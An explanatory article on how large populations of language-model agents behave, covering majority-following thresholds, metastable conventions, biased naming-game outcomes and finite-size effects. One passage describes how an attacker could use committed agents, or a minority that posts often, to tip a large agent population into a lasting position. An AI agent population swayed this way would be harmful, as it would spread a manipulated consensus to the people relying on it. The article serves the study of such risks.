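# Behaviors of AI agent populations that appear only at large scale

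## Population size, networks and what counts as a scale effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives messages, keeps some memory of earlier events and chooses what to do next. An agent population is a set of agents that can affect one another, directly or through others, and its size, N, is the number of agents. A large population can settle on a biased convention, lose the ability to agree, keep a malicious message in circulation or stop punishing cheats, none of which a single agent or small group does. Most of the vocabulary for these behaviors comes from physicists, epidemiologists and evolutionary biologists, who studied systems of many interacting parts long before language models existed.

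*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent takes into account about the rest of the population comes from the prompt the harness wrote.

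"Scale" here means the number of agents, N, whereas in most writing about AI it means the size of the language model, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The two vary independently. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, kept the model fixed, for instance at the 32 billion parameters of Qwen QwQ-32B, while increasing N to about ten thousand. They ran the larger populations on stored tables of the model's choices. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, draw the same distinction and note that some simulation platforms now assemble between ten thousand and a million agents.

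*More Is Different*, an essay in *Science* by the physicist Anderson (1972), is the standard reference for the general idea that a large collection behaves in ways its parts do not. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that the rest of science could be worked out from them. *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, a retrospective by eight scientists, singles out his sentence "At each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". He based his case on broken symmetry, in which a large system ends up in one of several outcomes that the laws treat alike. Populations of agents can also break symmetry. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had 24 GPT-4o agents name an object with three equally good labels, and the population converged on one label, which differed between runs. However, 24 agents is a small population, and Anderson's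 title leaves open how large a population must be before new behavior appears. Flint and colleagues complain that most studies compare one agent with one population of fixed size, which cannot answer that question.

### Who meets whom

The simplest arrangement is random pairing, in which the software picks two agents at random at each step and they exchange something. In the experiments of Flint and colleagues, both agents choose a word simultaneously and both remember the result, while in Tanaka's, one agent speaks and only the listener changes. A population is well-mixed if any agent is equally likely to meet any other. As a network, it is a complete graph, with a link between every pair of agents. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), treats it as the baseline for comparison with more realistic structures, largely because the mathematics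 is tractable.

On a fixed network, each agent has a lasting set of neighbors, and the number of neighbors is its degree. All agents on a lattice have the same small number of neighbors. In a random graph, degrees cluster around an average, while in a scale-free network a few hubs have very many links and a large majority of agents have very few. Links can also be one-way, as on platforms where one account can follow another without being followed back.

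Agents may also write to a shared feed, and each reads a selection of the posts. A single post can reach thousands of readers, and the rule that ranks the posts strongly affects which agents influence which others. A public record, such as a posted list of agents that broke an agreement, shows every event to every agent.

The interaction group, meaning the number of agents that take part in one encounter, can stay small while the population grows. In *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, Toral and Tessone simulated populations of 1,000 to 1,000,000 in which no discussion had more than five participants. An experiment with five agents is different from one with a million agents talking in groups of five, even though each agent meets the same number of others at a time.

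### A repeated vote in small groups

The model in those simulations, which the physicist Serge Galam proposed, is a convenient way to see what population size does. Every agent is for or against something. In each round the population splits at random into small groups, and all members of a group adopt the view of its majority. Suppose that every group has three members and that a share p of the population is in favor. A group comes out in favor if all three members were, which has probability p³, or if exactly two were, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The expected share in the next round is therefore

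p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A starting share of 60% grows to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% in five rounds. A starting share of 40% shrinks in the same way, and 50% is the tipping point. Groups with an even number of members can tie, and under Galam's rule ties go to one favored option, usually the status quo. This lowers the favored option's tipping point to 34.7% when group sizes are spread evenly from one to five, so it can win over the whole population from a starting share of little more than a third.

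The equation is an example of mean-field theory. It tracks the fraction of agents in each state and assumes that every round produces exactly the expected mix of groups, and it is exact only for a well-mixed population of infinite size. In a finite population the groups form at random, and an unlucky draw can move the share across the tipping point. This departure from the infinite case is called a finite-size effect. Toral and Tessone found that chance can decide the vote when the starting share is within a distance of order 1/√N of the tipping point. The curve they fitted to their simulations implies that an opinion that starts at 36% wins about 69% of the time among 1,000 agents, 94% among 10,000 and practically always among 1,000,000, although each agent follows the same rule in all three cases.

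Language-model agents show the same pattern. Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". With eight agents the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 "Cat" won consistently, because chance no longer outweighed the agents' slight preference for it. Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation whose states are the possible contents of an agent's memory (1,365 states for a memory of five encounters and two words). They found that simulations match the equation's predictions above a certain population size. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports a similar result for the critical mass, the share of agents with an unchangeable choice needed to overturn a convention. This share can vary considerably between runs in small populations but settles to a stable value in larger ones.

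Mean-field theory can also be misleading. Toral and Tessone placed Galam's agents on a lattice and let only neighbors form groups. The tipping point then fell with population size, roughly as N^−0.48, instead of staying fixed. A population a hundred times larger needed about a ninth of the initial share of supporters. In the infinite limit, the favored opinion always wins, however small its initial share. In a finite population, a minority of a given share that holds the favored opinion loses below a certain N and wins above it.

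### Three meanings of "only at scale"

A critical size, N_c, is the population size around which the typical outcome changes. The lattice vote has one, and some groups of language-model agents apparently do too. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), found that agents running on a given model can coordinate only up to a certain group size. The usual check on such a claim is finite-size scaling, which involves repeating the experiment at several sizes and testing whether the results fall on a single curve once the axis is suitably rescaled. The results of Galam's well-mixed vote do so when plotted against (p − p_c)√N, where p_c is the tipping point. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of harmful agents in simulated financial societies, presents this as the general method for telling genuine collective transitions from finite-population effects.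 The distinction matters more to theorists than to operators, because a switch that would vanish in an infinite population can still occur in a population of 10,000.

Other outcomes shift gradually with N. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly an agent's choice follows the majority it sees (the majority force) and the agent's own bias towards one option, in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. As groups grew, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly and the bias tended to weaken, with no abrupt change at a particular size. A small test is more informative here because it at least shows the direction of the trend, but a gradual shift can still end in an abrupt change. The same measurements suggest that larger groups are somewhat more prone to collective misalignment when an opinion pair is already near a tipping point. Performance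 can also change gradually. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which describes the evidence on scale as mixed, cites a system of over a thousand agents whose results follow a logistic curve, rising and then leveling off.

Some events are possible in a group of any size but too rare to show up in a small one. If each agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of a lapse, 50 agents will almost certainly not commit it and a million will commit it about ten times, even if they never interact. Interaction can turn a rare event into a common outcome. Something like this probably explains the lattice vote, because a larger lattice is more likely to contain, by luck, one cluster of supporters compact enough to grow. An observer who saw only the final result would report a critical size.

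### How N enters the system

Population size mostly affects what reaches an agent and how long the collective process takes, rather than the agent itself. Most directly, it changes the chance of meeting the same partner again. In a well-mixed population of N agents, where all partners are equally likely, the next partner is a particular agent with probability 1/(N − 1). Two given agents meet about once in 49 rounds in a population of 50, but in a population of a million they in practice never meet twice, so any mechanism that relies on remembering what a partner did last time stops working. A fixed network prevents this, since an agent that picks at random among four neighbors meets each of them a quarter of the time at any N. Wu and Xiao compared the two arrangements in simulations with simple rule-following programs. Cooperation among random partners collapsed between 20 and 40 agents,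 whereas a ring of neighbors kept the same minority of cooperators from 10 agents to 100,000.

Chance fluctuations shrink more slowly. If each of N agents independently tosses a fair coin and scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, each score has a variance of 1. The sum of the scores then has a variance of N, and their average has a variance of 1/N. The standard deviation of the average, its typical distance from zero, is therefore 1/√N. The share of heads varies half as much, because it ranges from 0 to 1 rather than −1 to +1.

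| N | Chance that the next partner is a given agent | Expected meetings of a given pair in 50 rounds | Typical fluctuation of the average (±1 scores) | Typical fluctuation of the share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 5.6 | 32% | 16 points |
| 50 | 2% | 1.0 | 14% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 3.2% | 1.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00005 | 0.1% | 0.05 points |

The last two columns assume that agents choose independently, which they don't do when they copy one another. In one simulation by Wu and Xiao, agents decided in sequence and could see what earlier ones had done. The number of independent signals levelled off at about four, however many agents joined, so a large N does not protect against a bad early draw in this setting.

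The share of agents that a message reaches also depends on N. Gossip passed to four others reaches everyone else in a group of five but less than 0.1% of a group of 5,000. Wu and Xiao simulated victims of cheating who each warned four randomly chosen agents. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions at which the decider had heard about its partner fell from 75% to 1.3%, and the penalty for cheating nearly disappeared. Replacing the private warnings with a public record kept that share near 93%, with no change in how individuals responded to a warning. The code itself can also make results depend on N. A reputation score whose update rule divided by N lost all its effect in large populations and regained it once Wu and Xiao removed the division.

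The time a population needs to settle depends on what agents pass to each other. Galam's well-mixed vote settles in time proportional to log N. Tanaka's naming agents need about N² interactions, or N rounds of N interactions each, and experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this. In *Finite-size effects on the convergence time in continuous-opinion dynamics*, Jo and Masuda (2021) found that the time grows with N on lattices but, on complete and random graphs, barely changes with N unless agents copy their neighbors perfectly.

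These results are compatible because the agents communicate differently. In Jo and Masuda's model, each opinion is a number and a listener moves part of the way towards its neighbor's number, so differences shrink steadily. In Tanaka's model, the listener receives one word sampled from the speaker's beliefs. If the population starts out neutral, only random variation in the sampling can break the tie, and the effect of that variation weakens as N grows. Tanaka's equations also cover the case in which agents pass on whole beliefs. Disagreement in a large population then shrinks at a rate of about 2α(1 − α) per round, where α is the fraction of the way that the listener moves towards the speaker's belief. This rate does not depend on N, except when α = 1 and the listener copies the speaker perfectly.

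Prompt length is the only route by which population size changes the behavior of the individual agent. In some experiments, each agent reads a list of the other N − 1 agents' current choices. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) assumes that an agent in a discussion, human or machine, processes only a few of the others' contributions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the critical size in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiments arises in a similar way, because the majority's pull on each agent weakens as the group grows, until it can no longer sustain a consensus. If so, finite-size scaling is the wrong tool, and researchers should measure the pull itself at each N. Prompt length alone does not seem to cause the weakening, since GPT-4o showed none when asked only which opinion was more common.

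The wording of a prompt can also determine whether population size affects agents' responses. Wu and Xiao told agents how many participants had reported a partner for keeping a donation, and found no sign that the stated size of the population affected the response. When they also gave that number as a percentage, the stated size did affect it. The random-pair design of Flint and colleagues avoids this problem because the prompt describes an agent's last five encounters and never mentions a population, whether N is 24 or 10,000.

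## Majority following and the largest group that can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, revised 2025), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested how large a group of agents can be and still agree on an arbitrary choice. Each agent supports one of two opinions, which have no content and are named only k and z, and the group starts evenly divided. At each step, the software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, which the prompt calls its friends, with the letter each one supports. The agent has no memory and does not see its own earlier choice. It replies with the letter it will now support. The software also swaps the two letters at random between steps, because models often prefer one name to another and swapping cancels a weak preference. A round is N steps, where N is the number of agents, so each agent updates once per round on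 average.

One run started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents. If a group was not unanimous after ten rounds, it split into its two camps and each camp started again. The fragments kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and a fragment of 25 agents agreed quickly. Whether a group agreed also depended on the model. Groups of 50 agents became unanimous in all 20 runs with Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, but in none with Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

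### The majority force

To explain these differences, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how an agent's choice depends on the division of opinion in front of it. They describe the division by the average opinion,

m = (N₊ − N₋)/N,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents supporting the first and the second opinion. An even split has m = 0, a 60–40 split has m = 0.2, and unanimity has m = 1 or m = −1. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

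P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The only adjustable number is β, the majority force. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very large β it always joins the majority. Suppose that 60% of the group supports k. An agent then picks k with a probability of 55% if β = 0.5, 60% if β = 1 and 69% if β = 2. Below β = 1 agents dilute the majority they see, and above it they amplify it.

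The same formula describes a magnet in the Curie-Weiss model, where each atom points up or down and is pulled equally by all the others. *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Curie-Weiss Model* (2025) lists neuroscience and economics among the model's later uses, and *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts related magnet models to debates between language models. The model is attractive for studying groups of agents because physicists worked out long ago how such a system behaves at each β.

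The average opinion m changes by about tanh(βm) − m per round, so it settles where m = tanh(βm). If β is below 1, the only solution is m = 0, and the group hovers around an even split. If β is above 1, the even split is unstable and the group settles on a majority for one side, made up of 93% of the agents at β = 1.5 and 98% at β = 2. This majority is never quite 100%, and De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia count a group as coordinated only when it is unanimous, so the last dissenters have to switch by chance.

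How long that takes depends on N. An agent that faces a nearly unanimous group picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. If this number is one or less, ordinary fluctuations soon bring it to zero. Setting it equal to one gives the threshold

β_t = (ln N)/2,

which is 1.96 for 50 agents, 3.45 for 1,000 and 6.9 for a million. Above the threshold, the time to unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, the time grows exponentially. With β = 2 and 1,000 agents, for example, about 20 agents dissent at any moment, and if they choose independently, the chance that none does is roughly one in 500 million.

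A group with β = 3.75, the value that reproduced the coordination times of GPT-4 Turbo, would stay above the threshold up to e^7.5, or about 1,800 agents. This estimate is rough because De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive the threshold from when a typical fluctuation of m is large enough to reach 1, and they drop a constant of 0.35. Including the constant would halve the estimate.

Between β = 1 and the threshold, the group falls short of full consensus, but a majority still agrees. At β = 2, 98% of its members agree, whatever the group's size, which is enough for many practical purposes, good or bad.

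### The critical sizes and Dunbar's number

Even with a constant β, a growing group would eventually fail to reach unanimity, because the threshold, (ln N)/2, rises with group size N. For most models β also fell as the group grew, so it reached the threshold at a smaller size. This critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Direct evidence on the largest groups is thin, because the coordination time of GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, and AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a summary from the University of Konstanz, gives the same range of sizes.

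The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia compare the critical size with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. Robin Dunbar estimated that number from the link between brain structure and group size in primates. On their plot, humans lie near the trend line and the best models far above it.

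The comparison with Dunbar's number is weak because that number is a limit on keeping track of relationships, and these agents have none. They remember nothing and receive a complete list of opinions every time. People who could see a running tally might well agree on a letter in groups far larger than 200, but the comparison includes no such experiment. Agreement among the agents also seems to depend heavily on the complete list. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that open models mostly failed to reach consensus without global communication. When agents could communicate only locally, most models formed groups no larger than random moves would have produced.

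### Newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin, an independent researcher, repeated the measurement in July 2026 with the same prompt and six models, three of them newer than the original study. He defines the critical size as the N at which β falls to 1 and the group no longer keeps a majority. Keeping a majority is a much weaker requirement than unanimity, so the last two columns of the table are not directly comparable.

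| Model | Majority force as N grows | Unanimity fails above, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* | Majority dissolves above, in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | falls | about 30 | not measured |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | not measured | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above threshold at 1,000 | beyond 1,000 | not measured |
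| DeepSeek-chat | level, about 1.9 | not measured | no limit found |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | too strong to measure | not measured | no limit found |

The choice of criterion matters most for DeepSeek. With a constant β of 1.9, its agents would hold a majority of about 97% in a group of any size but would stop reaching unanimity at around 45 agents. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed even weak majorities without error, so neither limit appeared. Itkin cautions that his method overestimates β in small groups, and he doesn't claim to match the earlier critical sizes. He also found that GPT-4o's decline disappeared when the prompt stated how many agents supported each letter, which suggests that the model had trouble identifying a weak majority in a long list. If so, this kind of limit should shift to larger groups as models improve, and a designer can remove it by supplying the totals.

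### Agents with opinions of their own

In May 2026 De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues extended the experiment to opinions with content in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, most of them political, along with a few harmless ones such as cats against dogs. Agents now have preferences that no swapping of names can cancel, so the formula acquires a second parameter, the bias h:

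P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

An agent with a positive h behaves as if the majority for the first opinion were h larger than it is. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the agent picks that opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split.

Gemma 3 27B favored "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and groups of 50 that started evenly divided always converged on it. Some runs ended on "biological sex classification" when 70% of the agents started there, and virtually all did when 90% started there. Groups of the same model always converged on renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at the start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call an outcome "collectively misaligned" if it is the opposite of what the group would choose from an even start. The term is defined by the models' own leanings, so a misaligned outcome need not be harmful or false.

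A group can stay on the disfavored side only if the equation m = tanh[β(m + h)] has a stable solution there. As the bias grows, this solution moves towards an unstable one, which marks the tipping point between the two sides, and at a critical bias h_c the two merge and vanish. At that moment the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the line m, so their slopes are equal:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β).

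Inserting this value into the original equation yields the boundary

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its inverse hyperbolic tangent is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2 ≈ 0.27. Any weaker bias allows a metastable state, which lasts a very long time even though the agents favor a different state. The last column below expresses the boundary as the behavior of a single agent that sees an even split.

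| β | h_c | Chance of picking the favored opinion at an even split, when h = h_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

Strong conformity can thus keep a group in a position that its members would almost never choose when the group is evenly split. Testing a single agent alone would show a clear preference but would not reveal this problem.

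More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues took 20 random pairs per model and ran each ten times, starting with 95% of the agents holding the disfavored opinion. Groups mostly kept that opinion when the pair was inside the region and mostly returned to the favored one when it was outside. In each of three model families, the larger model tended to have the higher β, but the difference was large only for Qwen 2.5.

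### Why metastable states last longer in larger groups

A group leaves a metastable state when, by chance, enough agents pick the favored opinion at about the same time to push the average past the tipping point. The pull back towards the metastable majority does not depend on the group size N, but the fluctuations of the average shrink as 1/√N. Escape therefore becomes less likely with every agent added, and in the Curie-Weiss model the expected wait grows roughly as e^(NΔ), where Δ is the barrier height per agent.

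At β = 2 and h = 0.2, Δ is about 0.039. The exponential factor is 7 for 50 agents, about 2,400 for 200 agents and nearly 300 million for 500. In a test, a group of 50 agents might soon correct itself, while a group of 500 with the same individual behavior would in practice remain stuck.

Larger populations are also less likely to enter such a state by chance. For the same values, the tipping point is a 28.5% share for the favored opinion. If each agent's starting opinion is set by a coin toss, about 5% of groups of ten start below that share, compared with about 0.1% of groups of 50 and practically no groups of 1,000. A large population needs some cause other than chance, such as a biased starting point or a coordinated minority.

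### Committed agents and hysteresis

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues provided the push by adding committed agents, which never change their opinion and which they call stubborn agents. When they added 35 committed agents supporting biological sex classification to 50 regular Gemma agents, the regular agents adopted that position and kept it after the committed agents were removed. For a pair of opinions on renewable energy, which lies outside the metastable region, even 225 committed agents produced only a temporary change.

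To cover this case, the theory only has to account for the committed agents' effect on m, since regular agents respond to the average opinion of everyone on their list. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of regular ones. The original majority disappears when z exceeds a critical value z_c, which follows from the same tangency argument as h_c. With β = 2 and no bias, z_c is about 0.19, or roughly ten committed agents for every 50 regular ones. With a bias of 0.1, z_c is about 0.28 for moving the group against its bias and 0.11 for moving it back. The tipping points observed across the nine models clustered around the predicted values, and some were below 0.1.

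Because z_c is a ratio, the number of committed agents needed rises in proportion to N. The time the result lasts rises exponentially with N. An attacker with enough committed agents to tip a large population would therefore get a much more durable result than in a small one. The attacker might not need the full number, since agents respond to the opinions they see, and a minority that posts more often than others can look larger than it is.

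The dependence on past influence is an example of hysteresis, familiar from iron that stays magnetized after the magnet is gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues traced it by changing the committed group step by step from 30 supporters of one opinion to 30 supporters of the other, and back again. The regular agents switched opinions at a different point in each direction. With no committed agents present, they could therefore hold either opinion, depending on which one the committed agents had supported earlier, even though the regular agents had no memory. Part of the gap between the two switching points may be delay, because each setting lasted only 50 updates, or about one per regular agent, before the measurements began. The experiment in which the committed agents left for good does not have this weakness.

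A committed minority can also prevent consensus without tipping the population. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but the rate of consensus fell from 100% to 0% for a Llama model and from 91% to 70% for Qwen-7B. The paper presents this as a departure from models of human opinion, in which a committed minority typically wins the others over. However, the Curie-Weiss model also allows for it. At β = 2 without bias, a 10% minority is below the tipping point, but it shrinks the majority among the regular agents from 98% to 94%, which makes unanimity much less likely.

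### Does the majority force weaken as groups grow?

The majority force β fell as the number of agents N grew for most of the 2024 models that chose between letters, but it stayed roughly level for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, which chose between substantive opinions. A large population cannot sustain any majority, including a bad one, if β falls far enough, but if β stays level, each added agent makes a bad majority harder to dislodge. The result for the later models comes from only three opinion pairs, and no model took part in both size comparisons, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference.

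Differences between models are the best-supported explanation. Itkin used the same prompt and the same two letters throughout, but β still fell in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, while in DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 it stayed level or was too strong to measure. Changing the model is therefore enough to change the trend.

The prompts also differ, since one refers to friends and the other to AI agents. Wording affects the curve at a given size. With two of five wordings, the formula no longer fitted Llama 3 70B's curve well, and rewording the prompt for the opinion pairs shifted β and h enough to move some pairs across the metastable boundary. It is unknown whether wording also affects the trend with N, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Itkin's models diverged under identical wording.

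The content of the opinions could affect the measured β because of the way letters are swapped. Swapping cancels a preference for one letter, but it also flattens the measured curve. If the preference has strength h, the slope at an even split drops from β to β/cosh²(βh), so an agent with β = 3 and h = 0.2 would look like an agent with β of about 2.1. If the preference grew with the length of the list, β would appear to fall even though the agents followed majorities as strongly as before. This is speculative. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found only a mild preference between k and z, and biases on the opinion pairs tended to weaken in larger groups.

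Other conformity experiments cover too narrow a range of group sizes to settle the matter. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing the number of other participants from five to ten often made no significant difference, and that in many cases five had more influence than ten. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measured conformity rates of 55–65% among GPT-4o-mini agents in groups of 10 to 40, with no trend by group size, but it prompted the agents to fit in. A more decisive experiment would test the same old and new models with both prompts, on letters and on real opinions, in groups ranging from 20 to at least 1,000 agents.

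## How population size decides which convention wins

In the majority-following experiments, every agent read a list of all the others' opinions. In the naming game, an agent knows only what happened in its own recent encounters, so a convention has to spread from pair to pair. Researchers use the game to study how a community without a central authority develops a shared vocabulary. In the minimal version, each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. A randomly chosen speaker says one word from its list to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer knows the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Simulated populations that follow these rules end up sharing one word, and so did people who played a similar game in the laboratory.

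Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a variant of the game. The software pairs two agents at random, and both simultaneously choose a name from a short list. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they differ. The prompt lists the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points won or lost. The agent must then give Player 1's next move in what the prompt describes as a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". The agent therefore has no sign that its partner keeps changing, and it gains points only by matching its current partner.

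### Biased conventions from neutral agents

Ashery and colleagues ran populations of 24 agents on four models, with ten letters as the possible names. Every population settled on a single letter, and all except those on Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, did so within 15 rounds. Llama 3 70B populations also reached consensus with 200 agents, in about as many rounds as with 24, and with all 26 letters available.

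Some letters won much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, populations always chose "A" because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it first. In a test with only the letters Q and M, agents from all four models showed no significant preference in their first choice, but the populations still favored M.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to the way agents react to their first few encounters. Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from half. They almost always repeated a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch. By the third encounter, however, their reactions to the two letters differed:

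| First two encounters | Picks M after a partner chose M | Picks Q after a partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, mismatch | 85% | 45% |
| Match, mismatch | 94% | 84% |
| Mismatch, match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Match, match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. The difference is largest after two mismatches, when agents usually adopt their last partner's letter if it is M but do so less than half the time if it is Q. Averaged over all eight histories, the chance of picking M is 56.3%. Later encounters increase this lead because agents meet M and match on it more often. A standard bias test, which asks the model to choose without any history, would miss this preference.

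Barrie and Törnberg objected that such results could reflect data leakage, in which models absorb relevant material during training. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that leakage can spoil some experiments with many agents but deny that it rules out studying emergent behavior. The most relevant evidence is in the supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, where biased conventions also emerged under two differently worded prompts and when the names were random six-character strings. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed a strong bias by the second encounter. A model trained on descriptions of the naming game might have learned that players should converge, but it could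 hardly have learned from them which of two random strings wins. The preference must still come from training in some way, since the agents have no other source for it.

### Replacing the model with a table

Running a language model for every choice limits such experiments to small populations. Ten rounds among 10,000 agents, with 10,000 encounters per round, would take 200,000 calls to the model, and estimating how often each word wins takes hundreds of runs. Flint and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the earlier study, avoided these repeated calls by measuring the model's behavior once and storing the results. They posted the work in October 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in August 2026.

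They allowed only two words. An encounter then has four possible outcomes for an agent, since it and its partner can each choose either word. A memory of h encounters has 4^h possible contents, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can be in

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

memory states, including the empty one. For each state, Flint and colleagues wrote the prompt that an agent would receive and recorded the scores that the model gave to the two words at the point in its answer where the choice appears. Scores w₁ and w₂ translate into a probability of choosing the first word,

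q = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁ − w₂)/T)),

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At their setting of T = 0.5, a word whose score is one point higher has an 88% chance.

The simulation then needs only the table of these probabilities. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, looks up q for each one's memory state and draws their words with those probabilities. It adds the result to both memories and deletes the oldest encounter from any memory that holds more than five. A run ends when at least 98% of the last 3N encounters were matches, or after 1,000 rounds.

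Because an agent's choice depends only on its prompt, and the prompt only on its memory, the table should in principle reproduce the model's behavior exactly. Flint and colleagues checked this by asking Microsoft's Phi-4 for 1,000 full answers in each of the 64 states of a complete three-encounter memory. In four states the answers differed significantly from the table at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. They also compared direct runs of whole populations with runs using the table, for three combinations of model and word pair, and the shares of wins agreed closely. There were only 20 or 50 direct runs per population size, so the standard error is up to 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 7 with 50. These population comparisons therefore rule out large errors in the table but not small ones, which could matter where the two words are almost equally strong.

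### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

Using the stored tables, Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 24 agents for each of eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. They chose pairs with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", because earlier research had found models to be biased on them. They compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the population settled on, and found that the two differed in three ways. GPT-4o and Llama each showed all three.

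For "American" and "Mexican", the population amplified an existing preference, so "Mexican" won more often than individual agents picked it. For "White" and "African", agents had no initial preference, but the population favored "African". For "straight" and "gay", agents initially leaned towards "straight", but the population favored "gay". The minimal naming game can reproduce only the amplification, because its agents have a fixed bias regardless of what they remember.

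A population can reverse the individual bias because that bias describes an agent with an empty memory, and each agent is in that state only once. All its later choices depend on the other 1,364 entries of the table, which can favor the other word.

The direction of the bias varied between models, although individual agents had nearly identical first choices. Qwen and Phi-4 populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". Llama populations almost always chose the same word of a pair, whereas collective effects in GPT-4o were mild. Flint and colleagues call these departures collective misalignment. Here too, the term implies no conflict with human values, according to a press release from City St George's, a London university.

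### From a lottery to a certain winner

As the number of agents grows, one of the two words wins more often. Flint and colleagues call it the strong word and the other the weak word. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the strong word is "African", which won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents (62.6% in the preprint), 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and, to three digits, 100% with 1,000. The agents follow the same table at all four population sizes.

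A simple calculation gives nearly the same numbers. Suppose that the agents' reactions push the population towards the strong word with a fixed strength, while the chance fluctuations that could carry it the other way shrink as 1/√N. The strong word then wins with a probability of about

Φ(c√N),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the strength of the push relative to the fluctuations. Setting c = 0.184 to match the result for 10 agents gives 63% for 3 agents, 97% for 100 and practically 100% for 1,000.

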